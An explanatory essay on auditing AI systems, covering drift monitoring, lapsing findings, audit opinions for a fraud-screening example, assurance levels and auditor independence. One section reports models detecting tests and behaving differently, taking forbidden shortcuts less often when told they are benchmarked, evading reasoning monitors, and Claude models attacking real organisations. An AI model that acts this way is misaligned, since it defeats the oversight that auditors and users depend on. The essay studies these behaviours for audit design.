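A company can watch for such problems between audits by continuously tracking some figures. For the lender, the most useful early warning signs are changes in the mix of applicants, the distribution of scores, the share of each group that the software flags, and how often officers overrule it. For the chatbot, they include changes in refusals, blocked attacks and complaints. The lender should also run the same few hundred test inputs every day, because a sudden change in the answers may be the first sign that its supplier has updated the model.

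These early figures don't measure error rates or calibration, because both depend on outcomes that arrive late. If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and judges each after a year, and its model goes wrong in January, it will have made about 12,000 loans using the faulty model before the first month's results are complete. Counting defaults before the year is up makes recent loans look too safe. If defaults come evenly through the year, a group of loans with a true default rate of 10% will show 2.5% after three months. The lender should compare loans of the same age, such as this spring's and last spring's, each after three months.

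Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records even though it was useful.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A lender that checks ten figures every week makes 520 checks a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 26 of these will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. If the lender reacts only to results more than three standard deviations from normal, it can expect one or two false alarms a year, but it will be slower to notice small changes.

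Suppose 250 people apply each week and the software normally flags 15% of them. The upper limit is then about 22%. If the true rate rises to 18%, only about 6% of weeks will exceed the limit, so the alarm will take about 17 weeks to go off, on average.

A cumulative sum chart can detect the change sooner. Each week, the program subtracts 16.5%, the midpoint between 15% and 18%, from the flagged share and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10 percentage points, the lender would notice the rise after about seven weeks on average, with fewer false alarms than under the first rule.

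Small groups are harder to monitor. Group B might supply 45 of the 250 applicants, and the software normally flags about 32% of Group B. With so few people, the upper limit for the group's weekly rate is about 53%. The lender would do better to check Group B's rate every quarter than to react to every unusual week.

### When a finding should lapse

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and often the cause will be harmless. Some known changes should lead to new testing without waiting for one, but the auditor need not repeat everything:

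| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All three |
| New threshold | Error rates by group, evasion attacks, and calibration near the new threshold |
| New chatbot instructions or filter | Attacks, ordinary requests, and paired inputs for different groups |
| New market or language | All three, for the new users |
| Officers stop reviewing flags | Final decisions by group, and attacks that reviewers used to catch |

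A serious incident or a newly published attack should also prompt a retest.

Brundage and colleagues would have each audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and what would count as a material change. If a condition failed, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. They would check things that change faster more often, with deep reviews of governance once or twice a year, reviews after events such as a new release, and automated monitoring of the system's behaviour.

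For the lender, an auditor might write: "The false positive gap between Groups A and B is no more than 5 points. This finding holds for model version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.30, while Group B makes up 14% to 22% of applicants. It expires on June 30." The finding needs an expiry date because the lender can check the first three conditions today, but if the relationship between debt and default changed, the lender would only find out months later.

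Under this scheme, a developer that updates its product every week could always be waiting for a new certificate, and a rule strict enough to catch every harmful change would also catch many harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system must be to count as material. The auditor and the company could at least decide in advance which common kinds of change count. The alerts should also go directly to the auditor, since a company has little reason to announce that its certificate has lapsed.

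### Models that behave differently under test

The lender's scoring formula gives an applicant the same score whether or not an auditor is watching, but the lender could still cheat. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault. Auditors can guard against this by keeping their test cases secret and checking that the system they tested is the one in use.

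A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query results as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which is reasonable for a fixed formula but not for a language model.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study by the research programme MATS and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro could use clues such as formatting to distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people could, though they tended to overestimate the chance that they were being tested.

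Recognizing a test can change one model's behavior much more than another's. In a November blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in one task. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the task because it was likely to show an effect. Still, an audit that gave Fable 5.2 this task with the added line would have found about a fifth as much cheating as one without it.

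A model's responses may also depend on who appears to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, published *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The study gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known AI figures, invented people at the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared where Anthropic's coding tool normally puts it, for example as an email address.

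The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and their estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. They also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

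The researchers then compared responses to Askell with responses to ordinary users in 24 models from several companies. Twenty-two were less confident with Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after a correction for multiple comparisons. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in its written reasoning in 64% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 30% and the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%. In most model families, newer versions did so much less. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user in under 2% of cases, but their behaviour still changed.

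An average shift of 1.4 points would overturn few audit conclusions, and Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in the situations they tested. Much of the study also measured models' predictions of their own behavior, which may differ from how they would behave. But results from a calibration test run on a famous safety researcher's account could be several points off for ordinary customers. An auditor can easily avoid this by using ordinary accounts and repeating part of the test under several identities.

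The decline in visible signs of test awareness is harder to deal with. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Forkast favours the second explanation, because the newer model thought about its grading more often at the same level of reasoning effort. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself.

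OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these findings and argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so a model that merely matches its predecessor's alignment scores is probably worse. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

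A model that always suspected it was being tested would behave consistently but might not behave safely. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude models attacked real organizations partly because they kept treating the internet as a simulation.

### Whether to sample real use

Chiodo proposes examining how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, because test environments "cannot be trusted alone." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, told Krywko that he was not convinced by random sampling of real interactions, since it doesn't let anyone anticipate problems.

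Sampling real conversations is the better way to learn how often a known kind of failure occurs, because the sample reflects any drift and covers the whole product. But a sample of 1,000 would probably miss a data leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and any leak it did include would already have exposed a customer's data. For rare or severe failures, an auditor needs tests designed to provoke them, even if the model may recognize some of those tests.

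The auditor can make such tests harder to recognize by building them from real use. For the chatbot, this could mean taking several hundred logged requests, replacing the customers' details, and adding an attack to half of them. The auditor could then replay the half without attacks and compare the answers with the originals. After allowing for ordinary variation between runs, this would give some indication of whether the model had detected the test. This is much harder for an agent that browses the web or changes files, because the auditor would have to copy its environment as well as the request. The replacement details also need to be realistic, since a page of obviously invented names could reveal the test.

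## Turning test results into an audit opinion

A test can show that a system wrongly flags 15% of the honest people in a group, but not whether 15% is too many. To give an opinion, an auditor also needs criteria fixed before the tests, a limit for each harm, a rule for uncertain results, a statement of what the audit covered, and a level of assurance.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Take an invented agency that pays housing benefit and uses software to look for fraud. The software gives each claim a probability of being fraudulent. If it is 10% or more, the agency stops the payments until an investigator has checked the claim. Before any testing, the auditor writes down three criteria:

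| Test | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Group performance | The agency stops payments to an honest claimant | No more than 5% of honest claimants in any listed group |
| Adversarial | Fraudsters learn a trick that gets false claims past the software | In two weeks, testers with an ordinary claimant's access find no repeatable trick, and they find at least two of three weaknesses planted in a copy |
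| Calibration | Investigators rely on scores that are wrong | In each band of scores, the average score is within 10 points of the true share of fraud |

An auditor who sees the results before setting the pass threshold could be talked into one that the system already meets. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour pre-registration, in which the auditor records the questions, measures and conditions for success before anyone knows the results. They suggest taking criteria from laws, standards, good industry practice and the company's own promises, but say that no accepted set is detailed enough yet for the most capable AI systems. The September paper *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), finds little agreement even on what the key risks are. It also notes that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors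 want them to.

Until such criteria exist, auditors have to justify the limits used in each audit. The agency shouldn't choose them alone, since it could choose ones it already meets. An auditor has no special authority to set the 5% limit either, because it is a judgment about how many honest people may lose their rent money. If no law sets the limit, the auditor should consult groups that represent claimants and publish the reasons for the choice.

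When a result comes with a 95% interval, the auditor concludes that the system meets the criterion if the whole interval is within the limit and fails it if the whole interval is outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the auditor draws no conclusion.

### When harm to a small group is material

In a financial audit, an error is material if it could change the decisions of people who read the accounts. The readers of this audit might be officials deciding whether to keep the software, so the accounting definition could leave out the claimants, who bear the harm and can't take their claims to another agency.

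Suppose 50,000 honest people claim each year, 4,000 of them through an interpreter, and the software wrongly stops payments to 600 of those 4,000. An auditor could judge the size of this error in several ways.

The 600 people are 1.2% of all honest claimants, which looks minor if the error is measured as an accountant might measure one against total income. With this method, the smaller a group is, the worse the agency can treat it before anyone has to take notice. If the software cut off every member of a group of 100, the error would be only 0.2%.

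A limit on each group's own rate avoids this problem, because 600 of 4,000 is 15%. However, a payment two days late counts the same under this limit as one that leads to an eviction, and a very small group may never have enough cases to test against it.

The auditor could also weight errors by severity. Suppose the wrongful-stop rate is 15% for people who have to wait for an interpreter and 3% for others, and a wrongful stop lasts six weeks in the first group and two weeks in the second. The average loss per honest claimant is then 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 weeks in the first group and 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 weeks in the second, a fifteenfold gap compared with the fivefold gap in wrongful-stop rates. But somebody has to decide how many late payments are as bad as one eviction, and a weighted total could let small gains for many people offset severe harm to a few.

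A single case of the gravest harms, such as stopping a seriously ill person's payments without warning, could count as material. No sample can prove that this never happens, so the auditor would have to test the control meant to prevent it, perhaps a rule that staff must phone the claimant first.

The most defensible approach seems to be to set a limit for each group, with lower limits for worse harms and a short list of harms for which a single case exceeds the limit. The weighted figures can help people choose these limits but shouldn't replace them.

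### Three results and a draft opinion

The agency's investigators check a random sample of 5,220 claims in full, whatever their scores, which avoids the selective labels problem. They find 220 fraudulent claims:

| Score | Claims | Fraudulent | Average score | Honest, with interpreter | Honest, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4,890 | 88 (1.8%) | 2% | 340 | 4,462 |
| 10–30% | 180 | 30 (16.7%) | 18% | 57 | 93 |
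| 30% or more | 150 | 102 (68%) | 70% | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 5,220 | 220 | | 400 | 4,600 |

The scores meet the calibration criterion. The result is least certain in the top band, where the average score is 2 points too high, with an interval from about 5 points too low to just under 10 points too high.

The software fails on group performance. It wrongly flags 60 of the 400 honest claimants who use an interpreter, or 15% (interval 12% to 19%), compared with 3% of other honest claimants. The software can still be calibrated, because most of the wrongly flagged claimants with interpreters have scores between 10% and 30%. These scores accurately reflect the software's uncertainty, but the agency stops payments anyway.

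The auditor can't reach a conclusion from the adversarial test. The testers found no trick that worked, but they missed two of the three planted weaknesses, so their result is weak evidence that no trick exists.

The evidence would support an opinion like this:

> We tested version 2.1 of the claims-screening software at a threshold of 10%, using online claims from January to June 2026. We did not examine paper claims or the investigators' decisions on flagged claims. The software did not meet the requirement for group performance. It wrongly stops payments to 15% of honest claimants who use an interpreter (95% interval 12–19%), and the limit is 5%. The rate for other claimants is 3%, which is within the limit. The software met the calibration requirement for all claimants together, but we did not test calibration for each group separately. We reached no conclusion on resistance to evasion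 because, although our testers found no way past the software, they missed two of the three weaknesses we had planted in a copy. We relied on the agency's investigators to identify fraud. These conclusions lapse on June 30, 2027, or earlier if the agency changes the model or threshold.

If the agency needs a single answer, it is that the software does not meet the criteria. An accountant can sometimes vouch for accounts "except for" one matter, but that wording would be misleading here because the exception is the harm that matters most. Averaging the test results into one grade would also obscure that harm.

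Brundage and colleagues also recommend that the report give the auditor's reasoning, recommendations and any reservations, and explain any omissions, including those caused by the company refusing access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a report template and a rubric for assessing both the process behind a system and its outcomes.

### When one repair causes another failure

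Suppose the software treats large monthly changes in income as a sign of fraud, and many claimants who use interpreters do casual work. The agency removes the data on income changes and retrains the model. In a new sample, the software wrongly flags 10 of 400 honest claimants with interpreters, or 2.5%, which meets the limit.

But the income changes also made it harder to cheat. According to their log, the testers had once tried reporting wages only in alternate months, and none of their 40 false claims got past the earlier model. With the retrained model, 31 of 40 get through. The agency has fixed the group failure, but the system now definitely fails on evasion, which was previously an open question.

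The agency could instead keep the old model but continue paying flagged claimants who score between 10% and 30% while it asks them for documents. Wrongful stops would then fall to 3 of 400 claimants with interpreters (0.8%) and 45 of 4,600 others (1.0%). If the sample is a tenth of a year's claims, about 1,500 honest claimants and 300 fraudulent ones would keep their payments during a check each year. At $250 a week for three weeks, paying the fraudulent claimants would cost the agency $225,000, or $150 for each honest claimant spared a wrongful stop.

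That trade-off seems worthwhile, but it carries a risk. A fraudster would only need a score below 30%, rather than below 10%, to keep receiving money during a check, so the auditor would have to rerun the adversarial test before giving a new opinion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an opinion also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The levels concern how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column reflects expectations in January 2026:

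| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Most of the company's statements | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
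| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment, and the paper calls AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

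An AAL-1 auditor might query a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the company had shown only its best test results, that auditor would not find out, but an AAL-2 auditor could by repeating a sample of the company's tests and interviewing staff. Under the standards of some other fields, AAL-1 work would not count as an audit. Even an AAL-2 audit is much better at finding mistakes than deliberate fraud.

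The framework covers four categories of safety and security risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. None explicitly covers differences in performance between groups. A model that gave dangerously wrong medical answers in one language could come under unintended behaviour, but a modest gap in error rates probably wouldn't. Brundage and colleagues also leave out companies that only use AI built by others, on the grounds that making frontier systems safer benefits everything built on them, but they accept that particular uses need their own assessments.

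The framework therefore doesn't cover the benefits agency, but the agency's auditor could still ask, as it does, what to take on trust. The draft opinion relies on the agency's investigators to say which claims were fraudulent. The auditor could reduce that reliance by having outsiders recheck a random sample of those cases.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who designed the controls

A company normally pays for its own audit. It helps if the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In AI, the auditor may also need the company's permission to test its next model. Accounting and similar fields often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, which has only a few large clients.

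Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding. They don't recommend any yet, for lack of evidence, although AAL-3 would require funding from someone other than the company. Insurers care mainly about harms that lead to insurance claims, so a public fund seems more suitable for audits of benefits software. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation, funding and independence, because safety claims now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

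Personal ties can matter as much as fees. The AEF-1 standard, published by the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organizations), requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company he is assessing, gave his shares to his sister, is funded by their father's charity, and receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation.

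Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people who understand frontier systems, because they have worked for the developers or own their shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead audits. That is a sensible compromise if the audit report names them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits.

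A company that chooses the scope of its audit can get a favourable report even from an honest auditor. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness," where the auditor examines the company's safest system and misses a riskier one. The benefits agency could offer only its online claims for testing when most people who need interpreters apply on paper. The auditor should get a list of every system and channel before agreeing to the scope.

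An auditor who helped design the controls has a different conflict. A consultant who advised the agency to stop payments at 10% would be admitting a mistake by reporting that the threshold harms honest people. Disclosing the conflict would not be enough, so someone else should do the audit.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks:

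1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

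In Fortune, Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a narrow scope and leave customers to mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from a rule that only qualified firms may do them, but her criticism is right. The accord's third layer can't reassure outsiders if the company decides what counts as an independent auditor. She also warns that smaller developers won't be able to take part if assurance is too expensive.

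### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies would be a much closer form of oversight. In an essay published on September 12, he urged the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly, and the evaluators would verify that it does. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings because they were unfavourable.

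This would give evaluators far more access than most have now. One concern is that they would become too friendly with the staff. The other main objection is to the redactions. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Lilian Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

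Chiodo goes too far, because publishing the details of an unfixed security hole would help attackers. The proposal's weakness is that the company would decide what is proprietary. An arbitrator could settle disputes over this, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. METR has already read an unredacted safety document and said publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Companies could also rotate the evaluators before they come to feel like colleagues.

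Staffing may be harder to solve. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work.

### Harms that assessment schemes leave out

Even a well-qualified, independent auditor can miss a harm that the audit scheme doesn't cover. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed schemes could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

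The newer schemes also have gaps. According to Mascellino, the risks the accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A developer could satisfy all four layers without measuring whether its model works equally well for different groups. Brundage and colleagues find that California's and New York's frontier AI laws omit emotional dependence and similar social effects. Their own framework omits slow changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

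These choices are partly justified, since a scheme that tried to cover every harm might test none of them well. But the harms that remain tend to be dramatic ones that a developer can test in a laboratory. A wrongly stopped housing payment is neither dramatic nor testable in a laboratory, and the agency's auditor will find it only if the criteria include it.

### Can an audit certify an unjust system?

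Even if the agency repairs its software and meets all three criteria, it might still have a policy of cutting off a family's whole housing payment over a $20 mistake on a form. Accurate software would help it enforce that policy more efficiently.

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its aim can give an unjust policy "impressive technical documentation." In what they call bias laundering, an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, auditors measure performance against that target, and the audit gives the choice authority with the public, even if nobody intended this. A hospital program that predicted costs accurately, and so overlooked sick Black patients, could have passed such an audit.

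They propose that audits also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The agency's auditor would ask why it chose software to search for fraud rather than, say, to find people missing benefits they qualify for, and would count the hours that honest claimants spend proving their innocence. Affected people should be able to influence the system's aim before it goes into use, not just report harm afterwards.

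A narrow audit against clear criteria produces findings that other people can check. Anyone with the same records can recount the 60 wrongly flagged claimants. A verdict that the agency's policy is unjust would depend on the auditor's politics, and the agency could use it to dismiss the whole report as opinion. Diakopoulos argues that the harder it is to criticize an audit's methods, the less room its target has to dispute what the findings mean. CDT (2025) says that testing a system against a defined standard can make a highly compelling case for a company to fix a problem or for keeping a product off the market.

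The reply is convincing about verdicts but doesn't rule out most of Ragnedda and Ruiu's questions, because many of them have factual answers. An auditor can check who chose the aim, what alternatives they considered, how long an appeal takes and how many succeed. The auditor can report those facts beside the three test results and leave the judgment to legislators, courts and voters.

A clean opinion could still look like approval of the policy. People don't take a clean audit of a tobacco company's accounts as an endorsement of cigarettes, because they know roughly what a financial audit covers. Few people yet know what an AI audit covers, so the agency's audit opinion should state on its first page that the auditor did not consider whether it is right to stop someone's rent money before investigating.
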